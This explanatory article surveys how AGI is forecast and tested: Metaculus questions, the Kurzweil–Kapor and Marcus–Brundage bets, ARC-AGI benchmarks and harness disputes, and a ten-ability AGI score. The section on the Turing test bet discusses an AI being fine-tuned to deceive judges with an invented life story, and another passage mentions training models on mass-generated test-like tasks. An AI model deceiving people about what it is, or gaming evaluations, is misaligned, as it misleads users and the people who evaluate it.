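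The harder question can resolve in any of three ways, according to the copy of its rules on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets every condition, its developers can state confidently and credibly that it does, or the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The easier question has similar rules, so OpenAI could probably resolve it with a blog post, if the post covered the four conditions and people believed it. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" didn't do this because he didn't mention the conditions.

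### Which conditions have AI systems met?

In February 2026 Mollick counted three of the four weak conditions as met, according to Blockchain News. He said GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test condition, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game. This count is a little generous, because the rules require one model to meet all four conditions, and GPT-4.5 fooled judges in five-minute chats, which may not be enough for the Loebner medal.

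| Condition | Best evidence by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: Loebner-type Turing test | GPT-4.5 passed a short test in 2025; the Loebner contest no longer runs | Untested in this form |
| Weak: 90% on Winograd schemas | Mollick credits GPT-3; companies rarely report this test for new models | Probably met |
| Weak: SAT mathematics | Mollick credits GPT-4, and newer models are far better at mathematics | Met |
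| Weak: Montezuma's Revenge | Astra has finished harder games, under easier conditions | Untested |
| Weak: one system for all four | No public demonstration | Untested |
| General: two-hour adversarial Turing test | No public trial in this form | Untested |
| General: assembling the model car | No public demonstration | Unmet |
| General: 90% average on MMLU | Leading models have scored above 90% since 2024 | Met |
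| General: 90% on APPS interview problems | Companies rarely report it; models now write far larger programs | Untested, probably within reach |

Most of the uncertainty in the table comes from tests that nobody has run. Once models do well on a benchmark, such as one that tests whether they understand pronouns, companies have little reason to run it on new models. They stop reporting it and move on to harder ones, so forecasting questions that depend on the old benchmark go unanswered.

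The one-system rule was probably a bigger obstacle in 2020, when the best game-playing programs couldn't use language and the best language models couldn't process images. Today one model can handle both language and images. The rule may even be too weak. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a developer fine-tuning GPT-5 (training it further) on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The same network would handle all the tasks and could talk about them, so it would count as unified, even though it might have become worse at everything else.

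Forecasters disagree about which remaining item is hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) names the Turing test, because it is the only item with an opponent trying to make the AI fail. Metaculus staff also read this item strictly, since judges in earlier Loebner contests had asked the chatbots Winograd questions. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" because of the Atari game and the one-system rule. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* gives the same two reasons why a question that seemed "resolved in spirit" years ago is still open.

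Montezuma's Revenge is hard for AI because rewards are rare. The player has to climb ladders, dodge a skull and fetch a key before earning one, so a program that learns by trial and error can play for a very long time without finding out which actions earn rewards. A model like Astra starts with information about what keys are for, and its training data probably included a guide to the game. It is debatable whether such a model would be learning the game, as the condition requires.

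Two amateur experiments from September 2026 suggest that Astra could do it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast had Astra play through Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in about 24 hours. But the game was paused while Astra thought, and Astra received the player's position as well as screenshots. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, using software it had written for itself. It won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. But NetHack is turn-based, and Astra played it through a text terminal with access to the game's source code.

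Neither run would meet Metaculus's conditions, which allow only visual input and standard controls. Pausing might be acceptable, since the conditions limit how much play the system needs, not how long it thinks. Someone with spare time and a few hundred dollars could perhaps settle the matter. Nobody has publicly done so, but that is better evidence of weak incentives than of what Astra can or can't do.

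### How the forecasts moved

TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that Metaculus forecasters in 2020 expected AGI in roughly 50 years. This figure is less exact than the later ones. The article doesn't name the Metaculus question, but its figure of 2033 for early 2026 matches the forecast for the harder question.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Source |
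|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | about 2070 | TechBullion |
| Before December 2024 | October 21, 2027 | July 31, 2032 | Metaculus |
| December 30, 2024 | October 14, 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | April 4, 2030 | Metaculus |
| February 26, 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
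| Probably October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 | Metaculus |

The date of the last row is uncertain because archived copies of the same list carry two dates, July 26 and October 26, 2026. October is more likely, judging by the number of comments. The harder question gained only four comments between February and June, then another 16 by the time of this list, and the easier one gained 65 after June 20. Such a rapid increase is more plausible after Astra's release in September than during five ordinary weeks of summer.

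October is the better guess for the date of these forecasts, though July remains possible. Forecasters put a 25% chance on weakly general AI arriving by September 23, 2026, which fits July better because it would be odd to give that much weight to a date already past. But the question resolves to the day a qualifying system first became public, even if the judges decide later, so someone forecasting in October who thought Astra might already qualify could reasonably bet on early September. Both questions were open on either date, and no resolution of the easier one has turned up since.

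The forecast wait for weakly general AI has grown at times as well as shrunk. At the end of 2024, forecasters thought it was about 21 months away. In June 2026, after 18 months of rapid progress, they thought it was 24 months away. According to Blockchain News, Mollick noticed in March 2026 that the forecast date was later than it had been before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. On the newest list, the wait fell to about ten months, assuming the October date.

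### Are forecasters answering the question?

Users of these forecasts have long worried that many forecasters react to the word "AGI" and ignore the written conditions. If so, the median reflects when people expect something they would call AGI, not when they expect the conditions to be met. Even if forecasters do follow the conditions, people who quote the forecast may treat the predicted date for passing tests on pronouns, school mathematics and an Atari game as the date when machines will be able to do anyone's job.

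The movements in the table are some evidence on this. The easier question's date slipped to 2028 even as models improved, which suggests that at least some forecasters were reading the rules, since only the neglected tests were delaying resolution. The harder question's median moved more than two years earlier between June and the newest list, although nobody had shown a robot assembling the Ferrari. A careful forecaster could defend this change because better AI should speed up work on robots, but it is also what one would expect if people were impressed by Astra and moved their date for "AGI" earlier.

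Another answer on the same list is harder to defend. In it, 357 forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians from different groups don't add up exactly, so this isn't a strict contradiction. Still, if superintelligence came first, it could presumably assemble the model car that the general AI question requires with little trouble. Some of these forecasters probably had the label "general AI" in mind rather than the question's conditions.

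Even the harder conditions may not amount to what most people mean by AGI. They are all short tasks, so an AI could pass every one and still be unable to complete a month-long project. Traders in a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that it would seem absurd to call the first system that resolves the harder question AGI. The conditions can also be too strict, because a system that did all the world's office work but couldn't control a robot would not meet them.

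### Kurzweil against Kapor

Bets between named people avoid part of this problem, because both sides have to agree on terms. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made the first wager on Long Bets, a Long Now Foundation site for predictions that take years to settle. They bet $20,000 on whether a machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *By 2029 no computer*). If one has, Kurzweil wins and the money goes to the Kurzweil Foundation; otherwise it goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

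The rules are much stricter than the usual chatbot contest, as Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial. The computer then has to pass in two ways:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

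Even a computer that the judges couldn't tell from the humans would fail the second condition in many trials by chance. The judges' rankings would be random with respect to the computer, so it would finish in the top half of the four candidates half the time. It would pass somewhat more often than that because ties count in its favor. A session has at least three trials, and the published rules don't state how many the computer has to win. A committee of three must settle such details. Each side appoints one member, and those two choose the third.

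Nobody has yet passed this test. When Eugene Goostman won a contest in 2014, Kurzweil posted a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was and expected many dubious claims before a real pass, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

Forecasters disagree about Kurzweil's chances. In September 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance of a pass. In November, the markets listed in Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* put the chance at 52% to 55%. The median forecast in October 2025 on a similar Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029, which would be less than eight months before his deadline.

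Kapor originally argued that judges can ask about anything in human experience, including what it is like to have a body, and that a computer would lack this knowledge. This argument now seems weak, because people have written so much about their bodies that a language model can describe a stubbed toe well. A better reason to doubt that Kurzweil will win, which comes up in Manifold's *AGI When?*, is that perhaps nobody will train an AI to deceive people well enough. To pass the test, a computer has to invent a life story, hide how much it knows and keep this up for two hours, but AI companies train their models to be open about being AI. A judge could also ask for help with something dangerous and see whether the answer sounds like company policy. So Kurzweil could lose even if AI had the necessary ability years earlier.

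That risk is probably smaller than it sounds. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and Kurzweil can call for a session at any time if he finds the money. The rules also provide for a final session in 2029, so this bet, unlike the Metaculus question, shouldn't stay undecided just because nobody ran the test.

### Marcus against Brundage

In 2022 Gary Marcus challenged Elon Musk to bet on a short list of tasks, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil's (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Musk never answered. On December 30, 2024, Marcus found a taker in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October.

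Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks, none of them physical. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he is more than about 91% sure of winning. The actual stakes are lower because each man has promised to donate his own sum whatever happens, so the loser mainly gives up the choice of charity.

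Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The AI may adapt somewhat to each task but can't be ten completely separate systems. A panel of judges decides whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if nobody has done it, whereas the Metaculus question stalled over tasks nobody had done.

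A year before the deadline, the tasks stand roughly as follows.

1. **Follow a new mainstream movie**, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the plot and characters. Untested. No one has published a proper trial on new releases, and the laughing may be harder than the plot.
2. **Do the same with a new novel**, reading between the lines as an ordinary reader would. Also untested, but it is close to what language models do best and is probably feasible.
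3. **Write brief biographies and obituaries** of *New York Times* length and quality without inventing facts. Untested. The prose may well be good enough by now, but one made-up marriage would spoil an obituary.
4. **Learn almost any new video game** within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Partly met. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, as the AGI Society notes. Those games are very small, while Portal and NetHack are large but old, with plenty of guides to read. Earlier models did badly when a game took practice. Epoch AI had three of them play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times, taking notes, and their scores didn't improve. Astra wasn't among them.
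5. **Write persuasive legal briefs** without inventing cases. Untested. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* has praise for Astra from a legal-software firm, which is encouraging but is no substitute for checking the citations in a hundred briefs.
6. **Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code** from a description or from talking to a non-expert. Partly met, as explained below.
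7. **Write Pulitzer-caliber books**, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help. Unmet. Fable's lapses of taste in Mollick's trials are not promising for a book.
8. **Write Oscar-caliber screenplays**, again nearly unaided. Unmet, as far as anyone has shown.
9. **Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries**, again nearly unaided. Arguable. The Riemann proof is the best candidate, but Claude had a mathematician's help. In September an internal OpenAI model also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for flowing liquids always behave smoothly.
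10. **Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.** Probably met. Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof. The bet asks for 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas, though only for proofs that build on mathematics already in the computer's library, and nobody has published that exact trial.

The sixth task depends almost entirely on the words "reliably" and "bug-free," because AI can already write programs that are long enough. In tests on a benchmark called MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for handling evolutionary trees, for $100 to $400. But they were copying an existing program, which is easier than working out what a customer wants from a vague request. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes 19 programming tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least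 sometimes but only four reliably. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on easily checked tasks that take people years, but 90% of the time only on those that take hours or days.

Marcus's own count is much lower. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that early in 2025 he predicted no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. In September 2026 he credited Astra with one or two, though he called it "pretty impressive" and accepted that it seemed a genuine advance, in remarks gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*. The gap between his count and a more generous one comes mostly from the untested tasks, for which the judges will have to consider what AI could do with a reasonable budget as well as what somebody has demonstrated.

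Even if the judges give Brundage every task except the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, he has seven, one short of the eight he needs. One reader of the bet objected at the outset that these three tasks demand much more than AGI, since very few people could do any of them, and told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal. The objection seems right as a point about AGI, but Brundage accepted the terms. Discovery looks like his best chance of an eighth task. The judges may therefore have to decide whether a great mathematical proof is a scientific discovery, and how much help from a mathematician still counts as "little or no human involvement."

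## What did the ARC-AGI tests show when AI systems mastered them?

Most of the conditions in these bets and forecasting questions require a particular skill, such as solving SAT problems or writing an obituary. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how quickly a system learns a new skill. AI systems have now mastered all three versions, the third within six months of its release, but ARC Prize did not take this as proof of AGI.

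### A puzzle with a hidden rule

Chollet's definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* is hard to apply directly because judging how efficiently a system learns requires knowing what it had already learned, and nobody can list everything a language model learned in training. Chollet therefore wrote tasks for which earlier learning is almost no use. ARC-AGI-1, which he published with the paper in 2019, relies only on "core knowledge," ideas people have at or very soon after birth, such as that objects hold together or that one thing can be inside another.

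Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Here is one pair from a made-up task, in the form language models receive, with numbers standing for colors (0 is black, 1 is blue, 2 is red).

```
Before             After
1 1 1 0 1 1 1      1 1 1 0 1 1 1
1 0 1 0 1 0 0      1 2 1 0 1 0 0
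1 1 1 0 1 1 1      1 1 1 0 1 1 1
```

1. Only one cell has changed. The middle of the left shape has gone from black to red.
2. An obvious first guess is that the middle of every blue shape turns red. The right shape rules this out, because its middle is still black.
3. The left shape is closed and the right one has a gap, so a better guess is that red fills any enclosed space.
4. This pair alone would also fit "change the leftmost shape" or "fill holes of exactly one cell." Suppose a second pair has a large closed shape on the right, and its whole interior turns red. That leaves only the guess about enclosed spaces.
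5. The solver now gets a new grid with shapes of other sizes and has to draw the complete answer, with every cell correct.

Most people do all this without noticing the steps. A typical ARC-AGI-1 task takes a person about 30 seconds, according to ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each task has its own rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help with new tasks.

### How the first two versions fell

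For five years, ARC-AGI remained hard for AI systems, as intended. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the tasks with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the $10,000 computing limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to figures from Chollet quoted in Willison (2024).

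OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks, but anyone could use those, and earlier language models had scored far lower. The difference was that o3 worked through a long chain of reasoning before it answered. ARC Prize reports that models without that step still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This is fairly good evidence that the test had detected a real change in what AI could do.

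ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that take several steps to work out. People need about five minutes per task. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that the version of o3 ARC Prize tested that April scored 3%, compared with 60% for the average person. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%. The developer Poetiq had reached 54% with a system that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and repeatedly revised its own answers. By the following summer, several models scored about 90%.

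It is unclear how much of this was learning in Chollet's sense. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on a task, wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)," the colors that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. The prompt contained only the numbers and did not mention ARC or any colors, so the model must have seen a lot of ARC material in training.

A company could go further and have a model invent tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times over. Any new task would then resemble one the model had practiced. Chollet called this "preemptive brute forcing" in remarks to Fast Company, which are reproduced in a forum thread, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. His definition should exclude skill gained through this kind of mass practice. ARC Prize thought something similar was happening, but could not tell whether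 it was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on March 25, 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and acts using a few keys and sometimes mouse clicks. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Models are told only that they are playing a game and should win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures, and they made the 110 private games differ from the 25 public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

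One of the public games, known only as cd82, involves a bucket of paint. Judging by the description in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a player who solves a level goes through roughly these steps:

1. Try the keys one at a time. One of them rotates the bucket and another applies the paint.
2. Compare the screen before and after painting. The direction of the bucket determines which side gets the color.
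3. Look for a goal. There is a pattern in the top left corner, and the natural guess is that the player has to copy it.
4. Plan backwards from the pattern. Turn the bucket towards a side that needs paint, apply it, and repeat until the copy matches.

Claude Opus 4.7 discovered the rotation by its fourth move and the painting by its sixth, but it never combined them into a plan, and it scored zero on the game. On another game, ka59, it finished the first level in 37 moves using the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept clicking the targets until its run ended.

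### How the scoring works, and who the humans were

ARC Prize scores each level as (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the human baseline for the number of actions and *a* is the number the AI took. An AI that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25%. ARC Prize stops the AI after five times the human number, so a level finished at the last moment scores 4% and an unfinished one scores zero. Later levels count for more because a player can get through the first one by luck or, as Opus did, with a false theory. An AI that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game.

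The score counts only actions, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without penalty. This is meant to measure how much experience of a game the player needs before it can win. The totals are easy to misread, because a score of 63% could come from an AI that finished every level but used 26% more actions than people did, or from one that played as efficiently as people but failed to finish many of the levels.

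The human figures come from a testing center in San Francisco, where 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

The human score of 100% in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) means that somebody has beaten every game, though not that a typical person beats them all. In the records in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, on the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. Everyone who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 12 people finished sp80. These records don't support the figure given by the newsletter writer Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, which put reliable human performance at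 over 90%.

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's count, but switched to the median in April 2026 because one lucky choice could set the earlier standard. The median excludes players who got stuck, so it is a higher bar than the ordinary participant's performance. Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

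### From half a percent to 100%

The table gives the main results. The figures from July 2026 on come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. That page doesn't state which harness produced each score, but its entry for Astra matches the higher of those two scores, so the November figures probably also come from the more generous setup.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
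|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% (87.5% with more computing) | – | – |
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | – | 3.0% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
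| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 10, 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

In July, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, Alberto extended the trend and guessed that the test would be saturated by the end of the year. It was saturated about eight weeks later.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra's notes, which used a private shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves had to come next. "Retract10 to2," for instance, was one step in a plan for moving a mechanism of color 10. Opus had failed to do this with the bucket. Gary Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called the result "extraordinarily" vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He added that the key question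 is how robust the ability is, and that he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks.

Before the launch, ARC Prize guessed that an AI might solve the games but would need far more exploration than a person. That was true of programs that try everything, but the best language models tend to flounder until they understand a game and then play it about as efficiently as people do. If that is right, Astra, which scored 62.7%, probably lost more points on levels it never worked out than on levels it played inefficiently.

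The score measures efficiency in actions but leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human participants cost about $13 per game attempted. The score also doesn't account for what Astra had learned before it started. ARC Prize tries to make that irrelevant by keeping the games new, but nobody outside the companies knows how many similar games their models practiced on. Chollet had expected the companies to target this test too, but at greater expense.

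### Why one model got two scores

Astra scored 62.7% under the standard harness, which deletes a model's reasoning after every move but keeps what the model writes in its replies. A game can last hundreds of turns, so the score depends heavily on the notes in those replies. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long.

OpenAI had raised the issue before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company wrote that it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, since the same model had solved an old problem in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. With retained reasoning and condensing switched on, Sol scored 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if every customer could use them and nobody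 had developed them for the test.

ARC Prize had good reasons to be wary of harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games. On one other game it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the score stayed at 0%. A harness like that can contain much of its designers' own intelligence. The Provider Adapter contains no advice about the games, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

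Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, far more than under the standard harness at maximum effort. She also rightly objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. But her title overstates the harness's role, since Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kind of help in July. Under comparable conditions, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8% without retained reasoning and 99.9% to Sol's 38.3% with it, so the model mattered a great deal either way.

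The standard harness tests every company's model on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model plays with the memory features its developer designed for it. It also seems fairer for comparing AI with people, who remember their own reasoning. ARC Prize has reported results from both since September.

### Did ARC Prize change its mind about what a perfect score means?

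In September ARC Prize wrote that it had made clear at the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI." Neither the launch announcement nor the technical paper includes that statement, though somebody may have made it at the launch event. An earlier ARC Prize web page, *ARC-AGI-3*, gave the opposite impression. It said that people could declare that AGI had arrived once a system matched human learning efficiency, and it presented the games as a way to measure that. Semafor accepted this view in its April article *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

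The caveat predates Astra, however. The technical paper calls the gap between AI and AGI a moving target that will need new tests. In December 2024 Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, a condition that no single test can establish. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a skeptical essay written when GPT models were still failing ARC-AGI-2, also argued that even a score of 100% would not show that a system was AGI. ARC Prize's position is consistent, but it should have stated the caveat just as prominently when scores were low.

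Its main reason, again, is that the games are closed and rule-bound. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar but more general worry, that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. *PotARCin* (2026) also notes that acquiring a skill in ARC-AGI-1 means inferring a rule within one task, not learning over a long period. ARC-AGI-3 extends this to several levels of a game, which is still far shorter than six months of work in an accounts department.

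### Is a test useful if it can only count against AGI?

In eWeek's *AI Skeptic Slashes AGI Timeline to 5 Years*, Chollet says there is no AGI as long as people can come up with problems that they can solve and AI can't. By that standard, passing a test can't establish AGI, although failing one can rule it out.

Such a test is still useful. When Huang first announced AGI in March 2026, the best models were scoring half a percent on games that successful players typically finished in about eight minutes, so anyone who defines AGI by learning efficiency could reject his claim at once. The recordings of the games also showed how the models failed, which an exam score seldom does.

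A pass is still some evidence that a system is AGI. If a failure should make someone less confident that it is, a pass must make them at least a little more confident. Otherwise they would know before the test that their confidence could only go down, and they should already have lowered it. How strong the evidence is depends on how easily a system without general intelligence could have passed. If Astra isn't AGI, passing without general intelligence was easier than ARC Prize thought in March.

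Chollet seems to have reasoned in this way. In August 2025 he had cut his forecast for AGI from ten years away to five. After Astra, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his forecast earlier again, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which doesn't give the new date. He became more optimistic about AI, whereas a poster in the forum thread had predicted that he would accuse the companies of gaming the test once scores rose. He still declined to call Astra AGI.

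A weakness of Chollet's rule is that it depends on how inventive the test writers are, and AI systems have mastered each version of ARC-AGI faster than the last. They took five years to master ARC-AGI-1, little more than one to master ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months to master ARC-AGI-3, which had taken about a year to develop. If this continues, new tests of short, self-contained puzzles will soon be out of date before they are finished, which would come close to meeting Chollet's condition for that kind of task.

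ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes itself better at making AI. Both are important, but few people could do either. An AI that failed such a test might still learn as well as an ordinary person, so failing it would not rule out AGI the way a score of half a percent on ARC-AGI-3 did.

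## Can general intelligence be scored across many abilities at once?

In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh complains that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems. He suspects that the "general" in AGI means no single test will ever be enough. Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with people, so IQ tests combine vocabulary, memory, pattern-finding and speed. Two research teams have tried something similar for machines, one adding the results into a single score and the other deliberately keeping them separate.

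### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus. The paper scores AI on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, the basis of most major IQ tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving many different tests to many people and grouping together the tests on which the same people tended to do well.

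| Ability | A typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a movie just watched | 2% | 4% |
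| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a movie seen last weekend | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy a text quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability divides further. The ten points for reasoning, for example, consist of two for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. A question about beliefs might be whether a shopper who picks up a can of moldy chips and walks to the cashier is likely to know about the mold.

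Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than providing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train on the answers, but two careful graders could reach different totals.

GPT-5 lost 43 points. Ten of them were for memory storage, and 16 were for handling images and sound, including all six that it lost on working memory. It lost more points under speed because it was slow with images and sound. Poor vision may also explain some of the lost reasoning points. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that leading models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when they received the problems as text. Adam Khoja is also one of the scoring paper's 33 authors. If he is right, the ten scores aren't ten separate pieces of evidence, because poor vision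 lowers several of them at once.

It is also unclear how a person would score, because Hendrycks and colleagues report no results from a human sample. They admit that 100% represents someone "highly proficient" in everything tested, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. A lawyer who has forgotten her calculus and can't hold a rhythm would score below 100%. GPT-5's 57% therefore doesn't mean that it had 57% of an educated adult's abilities.

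No official scores for newer models seem to have been published. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra's success at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it would earn most of the missing reasoning points, but gives little evidence about its hearing or memory. In October 2025, Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

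### What a zero for memory does to the total

Memory storage is the ability to learn something new and retain it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a model without it to a person with amnesia, who has to relearn the situation in every conversation. The imaginary model in the accounts department has this problem, so it is no more useful in June than in January.

If that model got full marks for the other nine abilities and zero for memory storage, its total would be 90%. But the 10% weight for memory storage is a choice, and a different weight would change the total. In this table, the other nine abilities share the remaining weight equally.

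| Weight on memory storage | GPT-5 | Full marks on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 4% | 61% | 96% |
| 10% (as published) | 57% | 90% |
| 30% | 44% | 70% |

The imaginary model would pass Khoja's 95% threshold with a weight of 4% but miss it with the published weight, even though its abilities are the same in both cases. It is hard to see what would make either weight correct. A firm that wants to replace an accountant might choose 30%, while someone who wants a contract translated might accept zero.

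Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this objection. They write that equal weights are only one reasonable choice and that the total "could be misleading," and they use almost the same example of a system with 90% and no memory storage. They recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. Another defense, which they don't spell out, is that the weights make no difference at 100%. A system with full marks for everything gets 100% under any weights, and a system with a gap gets less, as long as the missing ability has some weight. The objection therefore leaves the definition of AGI intact, but it does undermine the widely quoted 57% as a measure of how far GPT-5 had come.

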